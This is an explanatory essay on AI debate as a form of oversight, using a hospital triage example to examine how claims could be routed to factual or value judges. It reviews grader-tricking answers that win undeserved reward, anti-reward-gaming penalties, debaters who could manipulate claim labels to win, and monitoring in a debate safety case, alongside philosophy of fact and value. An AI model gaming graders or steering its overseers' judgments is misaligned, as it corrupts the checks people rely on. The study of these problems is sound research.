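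RLR³ raised the average score on 15 tests by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data, compared with training that rewarded only correct final answers. The more detailed criteria probably account for some of that gain. To isolate the effect of the programs, Yu and colleagues removed them and let a language model judge every criterion. Accuracy on ordinary answers barely changed, from 95.0% to 95.3%. But the rate of undeserved credit rose from 18.0% to 21.2% on answers designed to trick the grader, and from 11.5% to 15.1% on answers that discussed the problem without giving a final answer.

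Mechanical checks therefore helped most with answers that could win undeserved credit, and a losing debater has reason to make arguments of that sort. Answers designed to trick the grader still won undeserved credit 21.4% of the time on criteria with a program, compared with 13.7% on criteria that a model judged. The two sets of criteria differ, so this doesn't prove that programs are easier to fool. But a program can only compare the value it receives, and a language model still has to find that value in the answer. The hospital's verifier would have the same weakness if a debater could influence which number somebody took from the records.

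Labels can also apply to whole tasks. StepFun's *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes training another model that works with images and text. StepFun rewarded the model for correct answers on tasks with a known solution. On open-ended tasks, a preference model compared its answers with those of a more capable model. To decide which tasks were checkable, StepFun had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B try to verify each one four times. For the stage of training that used checkable tasks, it kept only those on which all four attempts agreed. A later stage used open-ended tasks that StepFun had selected because they had no definite answer.

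Requiring unanimous agreement is a sensible way to keep unclear tasks away from a strict checker, but it only works if those tasks can be discarded. The hospital can't drop "the system is safe" from the debate because four labellers disagree about it. Labelling whole tasks also hides the factual claims within an open-ended answer. One of the penalties StepFun used to stop the model from gaming its rewards catches some factual errors in these answers, because an open-ended answer earns nothing if it contains invented references.

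Nobody can label every subclaim before a debate, because debaters will think of many of them as they argue. The hospital could instead publish rules for familiar categories. Claims about error rates and waiting times would go to the verifier, and claims about what error rates are acceptable and what patients are owed would go to the panel. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* offers some support for deciding this early, because it treats when to consult a human as part of the procedure that debate is meant to speed up, not as part of the debate game itself. But someone would still need to label new kinds of claims, such as "the system treats patients with respect", during the debate.

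### Moving claims when the judges are unreliable

Unlike the systems above, which look at the content of a claim or task, *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) looks at the judges. It studies panels of three small language models that vote on whether a factual claim is true without looking anything up. A unanimous vote is reassuring if the models make independent mistakes, but not if they all make the same mistakes.

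JuryProbe first gives the panel a set of claims known to be false and records which ones each model accepts. It then measures how strongly the models' mistakes are correlated and calculates a ratio called false-consensus lift:

lift = share of false claims that all three models accept / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃)

Here *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the shares that each model accepts, so their product is the share that all three would accept if their mistakes were independent. When Zhou and Lin changed a number in a claim, all three models accepted the same 15.9% of the falsehoods that a stronger model could detect, about three times as many as independent mistakes would produce.

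A panel counts as high-risk if the average correlation is above 0.15, the lift is above 1.5, and the excess is statistically significant (p < 0.05). Every claim that a majority of a high-risk panel accepts then goes back to the same three models with a trusted reference text. Claims that the panel rejects stay rejected.

When the false claims contained changed numbers, the panel accepted 42.7% of them on its own and none with JuryProbe. If only the claims on which the models disagreed had been sent back, the panel would still have accepted 20.1% of the false claims, because all three models wrongly agreed on those. JuryProbe needed about half as many extra model calls as checking every claim. However, the panel still accepted only 58.1% of true claims, because rejected claims are never rechecked.

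The improvement came from the reference texts. Zhou and Lin point out that, for a high-risk panel, their method simply rechecks every accepted claim, so measuring the risk only determines whether to recheck. The method also depends on the quality of the references. In a test on scientific claims with a basic search tool, the share of false claims the panel accepted fell from 21.1% to about 2%, but the share of true claims it accepted also fell, from 59.5% to about 30%.

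The hospital could test its patients' panel in a similar way, by including some factual claims with known answers and checking whether members tend to make the same mistakes. If they do, it is especially important that the router removes factual questions from the claims it sends them. The results are also a reason not to treat agreement among several labellers as proof that a label is right, particularly if the labellers are similar models.

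The panel's rulings on values have no equivalent, because no trusted reference text states whether 12 in 1,000 is acceptable. A risk rating can also become outdated. In one test, Zhou and Lin rated a panel on claims that contradicted themselves, and JuryProbe left rechecking off. When they later replaced all the false claims with ones containing changed numbers, the panel accepted 42.9% of the new claims. The hospital would have to repeat its test whenever the subject of the debates changed.

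### Keeping value questions out of the debate

If every question in a debate were factual, one empirical judge would be enough. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (UK AISI, 2025) outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Here, the setting is an AI company that wants an AI system to help with its research. The sketch roughly meets the condition of having only factual questions, because it limits the system to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excludes those that involve value judgments. UK AISI expects people to have less systematic bias on the remaining questions. The company would log and monitor conversations between its staff and the version of the system that gives advice, partly to keep questions within these limits.

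Somebody still has to sort the questions before the debate. This may be difficult even in a technical field. One of the sketch's sample questions is which decision rule is "appropriate" for storing information in a piece of software. That question is empirical if everyone agrees that speed is what matters, but not if they disagree about how much speed to give up for reliability. The system's tasks also include helping staff prioritise research directions, which depends on what the company wants to achieve. Even a question sorted as empirical can lead to a value claim during the debate, such as that an experiment is too dangerous to be worth running.

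UK AISI also suggests that debaters could block certain types of claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. This would catch some problems that the initial sorting missed, but it would also give debaters some of the router's power, which they could use to block claims that hurt their case. The sketch is a plan for future research, so no results show how well the limits would work.

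A hospital that followed this approach would use AI debate to establish the error rates and waiting times, and leave the decision about adoption to its board. The board would learn about patients' values through ordinary meetings and consultations, without AI debaters competing to persuade a panel. However, nobody would then have a strong incentive to find the weaknesses in the value arguments, which debate is supposed to expose.

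### Who has the power to label

The systems differ in who sets the label, when they do so, whether anyone can challenge it, and what happens in unclear cases.

| System | Who sets the label | When | Opportunity to change it | Unclear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Investigator proposes, verifier enforces | With each claim | Investigator can revise a rejected claim | A model reads the source; unresolved criteria count as unmet |
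| RewardAgent | Separate model | Before seeing the answers | None | Preference model always gives a score |
| RLR³ | Models that write the criteria | Before training | While merging the lists | A model judges the criterion |
| STEP3-VL | Developers, using a model as a filter | Before training | None after filtering | Left out of the stage for checkable tasks |
| JuryProbe | A fixed statistical rule | After testing the panel | New test of the panel | Panel's vote stands unless the panel is high-risk |
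| Safety-case sketch | Company, through limits and monitoring | Before and during use | Debaters might block some claims | Questions involving value judgments are excluded |

Labels set before the debate are harder to manipulate because nobody knows yet which side they will help, but they can't cover claims that a debater invents later. Labels set during the debate can cover every claim, though by then both debaters know which judge they would prefer. The hospital could combine the two by publishing rules for familiar claims and having a router label the rest without knowing who made them. Debaters could propose labels, as Sauron's investigator does, but the router would have to confirm them. The hospital would also need a way to appeal labels, since a debater that spots a wrong one is probably the most motivated to report it.

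These systems' default for unclear claims is harder to use in a debate, because it would favour one side. Sauron counts an unresolved criterion as unmet, a cautious choice that avoids rewarding an agent for work it may not have done. But if the hospital treats "the system is safe" as unproven whenever the label is unclear, it will keep its nurses, and the debater who opposes the system can win by making the label unclear. Sending the claim to both judges and requiring both to accept it would have the same effect, while requiring only one to accept it would favour the debater who supports the system.

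## Why do some claims not sort into fact or value?

Some claims would be hard to route even if debaters never blurred the labels on purpose and the router was honest and careful, because neither "fact" nor "value" fits them. The case for this comes mainly from philosophy, so the evidence is mostly arguments and examples, along with one well-documented dispute in toxicology.

"The system is safe" could mix fact and value. The word "safe" may express approval of the system as well as describe it. Calling the system safe also requires deciding how much evidence is enough, which error rate to look at, and which deaths to blame on the system.

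### A distinction or a dichotomy

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that nobody can derive what ought to be from premises that are only about what is. In the twentieth century the logical positivists went further and sorted all statements into those that are true or false by definition ("all bachelors are unmarried"), those that observation can test, and those with no factual meaning. They put every ethical statement in the last group.

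Putnam (2002), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, argues that the positivists inflated the useful distinction between facts and values into a dichotomy. An ordinary distinction has a limited range, so it is no surprise when a case falls outside it, but a dichotomy has to cover every case. Putnam compares the fact/value dichotomy with the positivists' division between truths of definition and truths of fact. Physicists develop principles such as the conservation of energy partly to fit experiments and partly to keep their theories elegant, so it is a mistake to insist that such a principle must be either a truth of definition or a truth of fact.

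Putnam keeps the distinction between fact and value, following the American philosopher John Dewey, who accepted that it can help for certain purposes. Routing claims to two judges could be one of those purposes, as long as the router can also label a claim "mixed". With only two labels, it would have to classify every claim as either fact or value, which Putnam objects to.

Putnam also argues that science depends on values of its own, such as simplicity and coherence, but he grants that these serve to describe the world correctly, which is a different concern from that of ethical values. They needn't worry the hospital much, because a statistician who prefers the simpler of two equally good models hasn't taken a decision away from the patients.

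### Words that describe and evaluate at once

In 1985 the philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concepts" for ideas such as cruelty, courage and selfishness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Williams thought that whether a thick concept applies depends on how the world is, and that when it does apply, someone often has a reason to act. Thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate with little or no description. An act can be wrong for many different reasons, but it is selfish only if the agent puts their own interests ahead of other people's.

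Putnam's main example is "cruel". Someone who tells a parent that a teacher is very cruel has criticised the teacher and doesn't need to add that he is bad at his job. But a historian can write that a regime's cruelties provoked several rebellions, as part of an ordinary causal explanation. A router that sorted claims by vocabulary alone would give both claims the same label.

The philosopher R. M. Hare argued that some of these words are purely factual. He described a boy who hit a classmate for spitting in his face. When the teacher called the blow rude, the boy grinned and agreed. Hare concluded that people can call an act rude without disapproving of it. Putnam replies that the boy may have thought rudeness was bad but that his classmate deserved it. He adds that it is worth pointing out that rudeness is sometimes right, whereas nobody needs to hear the same about going to a restaurant.

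Philippa Foot, another British philosopher, used the word "rude" to argue against Hume that a value can follow from a fact. An act that causes offence by showing a lack of respect is rude by definition, she argued, and calling it rude condemns it. Critics answer that the same reasoning leads from "this is an overt sexual display" to "this is lewd" and then to "this is bad in some way", yet a person can accept the first claim and reject the last. The hospital's panel could give a similar answer to a debater who argued that a system that makes fewer mistakes than the nurses is safe by definition.

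Separabilists accept that thick words both describe and evaluate, but they think the two parts can in principle be separated. "Cruel" might mean "causes deep suffering, and is wrong for that reason". The empirical judge could then rule on the suffering and the normative judge on the wrongness. Putnam objects that "causes deep suffering" doesn't match the acts we call cruel. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain but weren't usually cruel. Someone who corrupts a gifted young person to stop them from fulfilling their talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels obvious pain.

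The philosopher John McDowell made a more general objection to separating the description in a word like "cruel" from the condemnation. If the two could be separated, an outsider could learn to apply the word to new cases without understanding why anyone cares about cruelty. McDowell doubts this is possible, because what cruel acts have in common may be apparent only to someone who can see the point of condemning them.

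Separabilists can accept this and still defend their view. Stephan Burton suggests that "selfish" means roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". The description limits which acts could be selfish, and the details of each case determine which ones are. Someone who benefits themselves instead of two others might not be selfish, but they might be if there were seven others. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka propose that a thick word may indicate only the general type of fact that makes something good or bad.

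These analyses may be right about meaning, but routing a claim to an empirical judge requires a description that the judge can apply without making the value judgment, and the analyses don't supply one. On Burton's account, the description alone doesn't determine which acts are selfish, and separabilists needn't claim that any existing language could express a complete analysis.

The factual and value parts of "safe" are easier to separate than those of "cruel". *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) describes two ways toxicologists think about a safe dose. Some poisons have a threshold, a dose below which they do no harm, and whether a dose is under the threshold is a factual question. Radiation has no threshold for causing cancer, because a single particle can start a tumour, although it rarely does. An acceptable dose then depends on how much risk people are willing to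 take. When Douglas was writing, US regulators set the limit at a one-in-a-million lifetime cancer risk for chemicals that act in a similar way.

Every method of ranking emergency patients makes some mistakes, so the hospital's question resembles the one about radiation. The hospital can replace "the system is safe" with a claim about the error rate and a claim about whether that rate is acceptable, and lose little that matters to the decision. Splitting the claim "the system treats patients with respect" wouldn't work. Waiting times and the wording on a screen are relevant, but any checklist written in advance would probably miss something the panel would find disrespectful. The panel would have to judge that claim as a whole, using the facts of particular cases.

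### How much evidence is enough?

Even the claim about the error rate may involve a value judgment. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Since evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should be much more certain before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

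Rudner bases his argument on the acceptance of hypotheses, which he argues is part of the scientific method. He doesn't rely on scientists' personal biases or their moral reasons for choosing topics, because his opponents could say that those influences lie outside the method.

The empirical judge can weigh these two errors in the same way as a router with an uncertain label. If a claim has probability *p* of being true, and wrongly accepting it costs *a* while wrongly rejecting it costs *b*, the judge should accept it when

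*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose the hospital's data make it 90% likely that the system ranks no more than 12 in 1,000 patients too low. If wrongly accepting this claim would be four times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold for acceptance is 80% and the empirical judge should accept it. If it would be 19 times as bad, the threshold is 95% and the judge should reject it. Two judges who agree about all the data could therefore give opposite verdicts because they disagree about how bad each error would be.

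Following a convention doesn't avoid the problem. Researchers often use a 5% significance level, which limits how often they find an effect that isn't there. Douglas points out that a stricter level reduces these false positives but makes researchers miss more real effects. A larger study can reduce both errors, but a two-year cancer study with 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

### Reporting a probability instead of a verdict

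In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agrees that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgments, and concludes that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should report how probable each one is and let others decide what to do. In his example, the probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free from active virus might be high enough to vaccinate pet monkeys but not children. The hypothesis doesn't specify who will receive the vaccine, and a standard strict enough for children would wrongly rule it out for monkeys.

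In a two-judge debate, the empirical judge could follow Jeffrey by returning a probability, such as *H*ₑ(*s*) = 0.9, instead of true or false. The panel would then set the threshold. Another hospital, with no nurses on duty at night, could apply a lower threshold to the same probability.

In one of several replies to Rudner that *Inductive Risk* lists, Isaac Levi distinguishes between accepting a hypothesis as true and acting on it. This distinction helps the hospital less, because the combining rule turns accepted claims directly into a decision.

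Rudner had anticipated the suggestion that scientists should only report probabilities. He argued that anyone who determines that a hypothesis has probability *p* has accepted another hypothesis, about that probability. Deciding whether the evidence is strong enough to accept it also requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answers that scientists should not accept hypotheses of any kind, including those about probabilities. He concedes that Rudner's objection is one of the most serious difficulties for his view and that such difficulties may be fatal to it. But he thinks they still wouldn't show that scientists ought to accept hypotheses.

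Jeffrey's defence is reasonable as a matter of logic, leaving aside what anyone does with the number. One of his examples is a person who would bet at odds of up to 4 to 1 that the ice on a lake is thick enough for skating. That person has a degree of belief and needn't first have accepted a statement about how strong it is.

But an empirical judge has to report a probability that other people will act on. Suppose one reasonable statistical model gives 90% and another gives 70%. If the panel's threshold is 80%, the judge's choice of model decides whether the claim passes. If the models give 90% and 97%, the claim passes either way. Rudner's objection therefore matters in practice when reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

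Such choices can have large effects. Douglas reports that countries that assumed a threshold for dioxin, a toxic pollutant, set limits about 100 times higher than countries that assumed none, such as the United States. Philosophers still disagree about whether advisers can avoid making such choices. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, defends Jeffrey using theories of rational belief.

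*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) suggests that scientists can avoid choosing between models by reporting the whole range of results, or by stating what follows if a particular assumption is true. They don't always need to give a probability. Betz cites the guidance for report authors at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. The guidance distinguishes six levels of knowledge. At the highest, authors can give a full probability distribution. At lower levels, they may be able to give only an order of magnitude or the direction of a change.

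In later work that Betz quotes, Douglas objects that scientists still have to make a moral judgment about whether their estimate of the uncertainty is accurate enough. Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as facts everyone relies on, such as that plutonium is toxic or that Africa is larger than Australia.

This answers the objection in principle, but a very cautious claim may not help the people deciding. The empirical judge might be practically certain that the system ranks between 5 and 30 in 1,000 patients too low. If the nurses rank 15 in 1,000 too low, a panel would learn almost nothing from this range about whether the system does better than they do. Someone has to decide when a more precise answer is worth a greater risk of error, and that depends partly on what is at stake for the patients.

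Hedging also doesn't remove the value judgments in thick words, as Betz acknowledges when he sets aside the criticism based on them. "The system is probably safe" still contains a judgment about what counts as safe.

### Value judgments inside the data

Douglas argues that inductive risk arises well before anyone calculates a probability. Her main example is a 1978 study by Dow Chemical, in which researchers gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers. A pathologist re-examined the slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and a team of seven did so in 1990 at the paper industry's request. The table shows how many female rats had liver tumours according to each reading, based on figures that Douglas reproduces.

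| Daily dose (nanograms per kg of body weight) | 1978 | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

All three readings found significantly more tumours at the two higher doses than in rats that received no dioxin. But at the middle dose, the 1980 count was three times the 1990 count. Even with a new classification system, the seven pathologists in 1990 disagreed on some slides and settled them by majority vote.

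A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as a tumour risks overstating dioxin's danger, which could lead to needless regulation, while one who counts none risks exposing the public to harm. The different counts don't prove that any pathologist's values influenced their reading. Douglas argues that pathologists should consider these consequences when the evidence leaves them unsure.

Blinding can limit the influence of a pathologist's preferences, but it wouldn't have fully worked here. At the two higher doses, the livers also showed signs of poisoning, so the pathologists could tell which slides came from heavily dosed rats.

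The hospital's figure of 12 in 1,000 also depends on reviewers' judgments about which patients the system had ranked too low. Suppose they found 9 clear mistakes and 7 borderline ones in every 1,000 cases, and counted 3 of the borderline ones. The empirical judge could follow Betz and report a range of 9 to 16, leaving the panel to decide how cautious to be. But if the reviewers recorded only yes or no, without noting which cases were borderline, the judge would need to have the cases reviewed again.

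### Choosing what to measure

An accurate error rate can still be the wrong one to look at. Suppose a fifth of the hospital's emergency patients are 75 or older, and the overall rates break down as follows.

| Patients | Ranked too low by the system, per 1,000 | Ranked too low by nurses, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 75 or older | 28 | 19 |
| Under 75 | 8 | 14 |
| All | 12 | 15 |

The system makes fewer mistakes overall but more among older patients. Every number in the table is empirical and a verifier could check it, but choosing which numbers should determine whether the system is safe is a value judgment.

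Using the overall rate may seem neutral, but it treats every mistake as equally bad. Let *w* be how much worse a mistake is when the patient is 75 or older. For every 10,000 patients, the system makes 56 mistakes with older patients and 64 with younger ones, while nurses make 38 and 112. The system does less harm when

56*w* + 64 < 38*w* + 112

which means that *w* is less than about 2.7. If a mistake with an older patient is three times as bad, the hospital should keep its nurses. Part of *w* is factual, since a delay may be more likely to kill an older patient. Another part concerns fairness, because older patients would bear more risk so that younger ones could bear less. The panel might also refuse to add up harms in this way, and require that the system be no worse than the nurses for any age group.

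The facts and values in this kind of mixture are fairly easy to separate, because the verifier can supply several rates and the panel can choose among them. But the hospital could also divide patients by language, disability or time of arrival, and it can only report what it has recorded. Smaller groups also bring back the problem of how much evidence is enough. Douglas notes that a study with 50 rats at each dose can't detect a one-percentage-point increase in cancer. In a trial of 1,000 patients, the hospital would expect the system to make five or six mistakes with older patients and nurses to make about four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whether to pay for a larger trial depends on how much the hospital cares about finding out if the difference is real.

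### Causes and blame

Whether a delay killed a patient is an empirical question, but whether the system was to blame for the delay can be harder to classify. Suppose a clerk types in the wrong blood pressure for a woman with chest pain, so the system ranks her too low and she dies while waiting. One debater says the clerk's error caused her death. The other blames the system, because a nurse would have seen how ill she looked.

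Both debaters may agree on everything that happened. The woman would have lived if the clerk had typed the right number, or if a nurse had looked at her. When the debaters call one of these failures the cause, they rely on a view of what conduct is normal. If typing errors are an ordinary part of a busy emergency room, a safe system should be able to cope with them. If the hospital can reasonably expect clerks to check each entry, the clerk seems more responsible. "Normal" can mean how often clerks check their entries, which is a factual question, or how often they should, which is not.

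Hume made a related point about ingratitude, in a passage Putnam quotes. Ill will or indifference isn't always wrong, but it is wrong towards someone who has shown us kindness. Hume concluded that the wrongness isn't a particular fact but depends on an observer's feeling of blame. We can doubt that conclusion and still accept that a description of someone's behaviour doesn't settle whether they deserve blame if it leaves out the circumstances.

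Thick words can also make a value judgment look like an ordinary causal claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the example "People are starving because of the selfishness of others". In a similar claim, "The patient died because of the clerk's carelessness", the empirical judge can establish what the clerk typed and what would have happened otherwise. But carelessness means falling short of the care the clerk owed, and the normative judge would have to set that standard.

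An error rate can depend on a judgment about who is responsible for a mistake. Suppose a hospital finds 12 mistakes in every 1,000 cases its system handles, and 3 of them began with a typing error. If the hospital doesn't count those 3 against the system, the rate falls to 9 in 1,000.

### How much of "the system is safe" can be separated?

Most of the claim can be separated into fact and value if the hospital has kept detailed records. The empirical judge can report error rates for different groups, a range that allows for borderline cases, the probability of each result, and what would have happened if someone had acted differently. The panel can decide which groups matter, what rate is acceptable, how certain it needs to be, and which mistakes count against the system.

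But the judges can't do this work independently. The verifier doesn't know which rates to calculate until the panel has chosen the groups, and the panel can't choose sensibly without some idea of where the rates differ. The verifier and the panel may need to exchange several rounds of questions before either can give a useful verdict.

Some claims would still mix fact and value. The panel can't replace "treats patients with respect" with a complete factual checklist, and the empirical judge can't report a range for borderline cases that nobody marked. Even with perfect records, the judge has to decide how precise to be, since a more precise answer is more likely to be wrong. The panel can give instructions about that trade-off, but it can't foresee every choice the judge will face while analysing the data.

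## How accurately do people and models sort claims?

Many claims are clearly factual or clearly about values, but a router can still mislabel them. No known study has measured how often a router mislabels the subclaims of a debate. The closest evidence comes from surveys that asked the public to tell factual statements from opinions, and from tests in which trained labellers and AI models sorted sentences from news articles and peer reviews.

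### How accurate would a router need to be?

Suppose the router mislabels 5% of claims and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it labels ten claims correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so a ten-claim debate has about a 40% chance of at least one misrouting. For a debate with *n* claims and an error rate of *e*:

chance of at least one misrouting = 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

To bring the risk in a ten-claim debate down to 5%, the router could mislabel only about one claim in 200.

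Real mistakes would probably come in clusters, because a router that mishandles the word "safe" may do so in every claim that contains it. An average of one mislabelled claim for every two debates could mean, at one extreme, that half of all debates contain exactly one mistake or, at the other, that the router mislabels all ten claims in 5% of debates and none in the rest.

Some mistakes would be harmless, because both judges would have given the same verdict or because the decision didn't depend on the claim. If only a quarter of independent mistakes changed the decision, about 12% of ten-claim debates would go wrong. This estimate assumes the mistakes fall at random, but a debater would want them to fall on the claims that matter most.

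### Surveys of the public

Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* reports a survey of 5,035 US adults in early 2018. Respondents read five factual statements, five opinions and two borderline statements. Pew defined a factual statement as one that objective evidence could prove or disprove, and an opinion as one that rested on the values and beliefs of whoever made it. For factual statements, Pew told respondents to ignore whether they thought the statement was accurate.

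Pew Research Center found that only 26% of people correctly identified all five factual statements, and 35% identified all five opinions. 72% got at least three of the factual statements right, and 78% got at least three of the opinions right. Someone guessing at random would get at least three out of five right half the time.

In *Fact-opinion differentiation*, Mettler and Mondak (2024) analysed a 2019 survey of 2,500 people that repeated Pew's ten clear statements and added two more. The average score was 59.9%, and 45.7% of people did no better than chance. For some of the statements, the table shows how many people labelled them correctly.

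| Statement | Correct label | 2018 survey | 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| US health care costs per person are the highest in the developed world | Factual | 76% | 78% |
| Immigrants in the US illegally have some constitutional rights | Factual | 54% | 54% |
| The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old | Factual (false) | Not included | 26% |
| Abortion should be legal in most cases | Opinion | 80% | 73% |
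| Democracy is the greatest form of government | Opinion | 69% | 58% |
| Diversity helps make America great | Opinion | Not included | 48% |

On the ten shared statements, people were right 69.3% of the time in 2018 and 64.6% in 2019. At the 2018 rate, a person labelling ten claims would make at least one mistake about 97% of the time, assuming their errors are independent.

The statement about the Earth's age was the hardest to sort. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many people knew it was false but called it an opinion because they felt others were entitled to believe it. A router that made the same mistake would send a false claim about the hospital's error rate to the patients' panel.

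These surveys classify claims somewhat differently than a two-judge debate would. Pew labeled as borderline the statement that extra scrutiny of Muslim Americans would not reduce terrorism in the US, because nobody could yet prove or disprove it, and 74% of people called it an opinion. In a two-judge debate, forecasts count as empirical, so calling it an opinion would send it to the wrong judge. Pew also classed as an opinion the statement that a $15 minimum wage is "essential for the health of the U.S. economy", which includes a prediction that a careful router would separate out.

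### Errors that follow party loyalty

Republicans and Democrats were both more likely to call a statement factual when it suited their side. Pew Research Center reports that 89% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans correctly classified "President Barack Obama was born in the United States" as factual. But 37% of Democrats also misclassified the minimum-wage statement as factual, compared with 17% of Republicans. On some opinions, the parties' accuracy differed by up to 32 percentage points.

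People can score low because they guess or because they favour their own party. The 2019 survey included three factual statements and three opinions that suited each party. Someone who called every statement that suited their own party a fact, and every other statement an opinion, would get exactly six of the twelve right. Mettler and Mondak therefore gave each person one score for accuracy and another for favouring their own party. On a scale from 0% (no partisan pattern) to 100% (every answer favoured the person's party), the average partisan score was 28.5%, well over twice what guessing would produce.

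Partisan errors were more common among people who felt much more warmly towards their own party's leaders than towards the other party's. The effect was stronger for Republicans. People with more education and political knowledge were more accurate, mainly because they made fewer unsystematic errors. They made about as many partisan errors as everyone else.

Some of these partisan answers may not be sincere. Graham and Yair, in *Less Partisan but No More Competent* (2025), ran four survey experiments in the US and Israel with 10,614 people. In each, one group only classified statements as fact or opinion. Another group first said whether each statement was accurate or whether they agreed with it, so they could express their political views before classifying it. This reduced the gap between political camps in all four experiments, significantly in three. Graham and Yair estimate that insincere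 answers had inflated the gap by about 50% to 60% in the US and 30% in Israel.

However, accuracy didn't improve. Some people had known the right label but given the wrong one to make a political point, while others had given the right label for the same reason without knowing it was right. When both groups answered more sincerely, the first group's gains in accuracy roughly cancelled out the second group's losses.

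A nurse at the hospital who opposed the AI system might likewise label "the system makes fewer mistakes" as opinion. Asking first whether she agrees with it could make her label less partisan, but these experiments give no reason to expect a more accurate label. Choosing a better-educated labeller might not remove the bias either. The surveys measured loyalty to a party, so it is uncertain how strongly loyalty to colleagues would affect a label.

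Hiding who made a claim may help a little. In a separate part of the 2018 survey, Republicans and Democrats were equally good at classifying three factual statements when the survey named no source. When it attributed the statements to Fox News, which has a right-leaning audience, Republicans classified them correctly 77% of the time and Democrats 69%. Attributing them to the *New York Times* or *USA Today* produced no gap between the parties.

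### Trained labellers

People with training and written instructions still often disagree. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 1* (Ruggeri, Muti and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for software that detects subjective sentences in the news. For the English test, three labellers marked each of 300 sentences from 11 articles on controversial topics as subjective or objective.

The English labellers scored 0.43 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when labellers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. In the final labels, 28% of the sentences were subjective. If individual labellers also marked about 28% as subjective, two of them chosen at random would have disagreed on roughly 23% of the sentences.

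When two people give a sentence opposite labels and only one label can be right, one of them must be wrong. A disagreement rate of 23% therefore means that the labellers were wrong at least 11.5% of the time on average. If some sentences have no right label, the rate instead measures how often the instructions fail to determine one.

Sahitaj, Li and colleagues (2025), in *XplaiNLP at CheckThat! 2025*, looked at 20 English sentences that labellers had disagreed on, taken from the competition's data. Some contained sarcasm, such as "What could possibly go wrong?" Others mixed an allegation with hostile language, such as "bribed by a globalist billionaire". Whether somebody took a bribe is a factual question, but "globalist" adds a political judgment.

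Subjectivity in this competition also differs from the value component of a claim. A sentence counts as subjective if it expresses its author's own viewpoint, so a journalist who quotes someone else's value judgment can still write an objective sentence. One Ukrainian example, labeled objective, quotes Donald Trump as saying that Europe has a big problem with immigration. A verifier could confirm that Trump said this but couldn't decide whether the amount of immigration is a problem, which is what two debaters would probably argue about.

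### AI models

The competition scored systems by macro-averaged F1, which gives equal weight to performance on subjective and objective sentences. A perfect score is 1. The table compares the best system's score in each language with the agreement between labellers. The agreement measures differ slightly, but for all of them 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The Polish and Ukrainian tests had only one labeller each.

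| Language | Agreement between labellers | Best system's score |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Romanian | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Italian | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| English | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Polish | Not available | 0.69 |
| Arabic | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Ukrainian | Not available | 0.64 |
| Greek | 0.36 | 0.51 |

If the best English system made equal numbers of mistakes in each direction, its score implies that about 48 of its 300 labels, or 16%, were wrong. At that rate, if mistakes are independent, a ten-claim debate would have an 83% chance of at least one claim going to the wrong judge.

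The competition took place in 2025, and current models would probably score higher. But a score only measures how well a system matches the human labels. When the labellers disagree this much, some of a system's "mistakes" may be more accurate than the official labels, and a system could raise its score by copying the labellers' errors.

The Romanian test may also have been easier than it looks. Ruggeri and colleagues sampled 300 sentences for it, but it contains only 206. If the missing sentences were the ones on which the two labellers disagreed, the test left out the hardest cases.

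OpenAI's o3-mini achieved the best Italian result by working from a list of 14 written rules, without training on labelled sentences. This is encouraging for a hospital, which could write its own rules more easily than collect thousands of labelled claims. The range of scores across languages is less encouraging. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a fact-checking tool whose subjectivity detector, trained on data from 2023, also varies by language, scoring 0.87 in Turkish, 0.78 in English and 0.74 in German.

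Fact-checkers use two related kinds of sorting. One uses software to find verifiable claims, meaning those that outside evidence could settle, which is close to sorting out the empirical ones. In *ContextClaim*, Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026) gave such software short summaries of Wikipedia articles on the people and things a claim mentions. This improved results by varying amounts in several of their tests. A hospital router might similarly do better if it were given a list of the records the hospital keeps.

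*When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) defines a check-worthy claim as one that is factual and also important enough to the public to deserve checking. Software that looks for check-worthy claims can therefore give a factual claim a low score because it is trivial. For example, "The hospital's clocks run two minutes fast" is empirical and could matter in a debate about waiting times, but it isn't worth a journalist's time.

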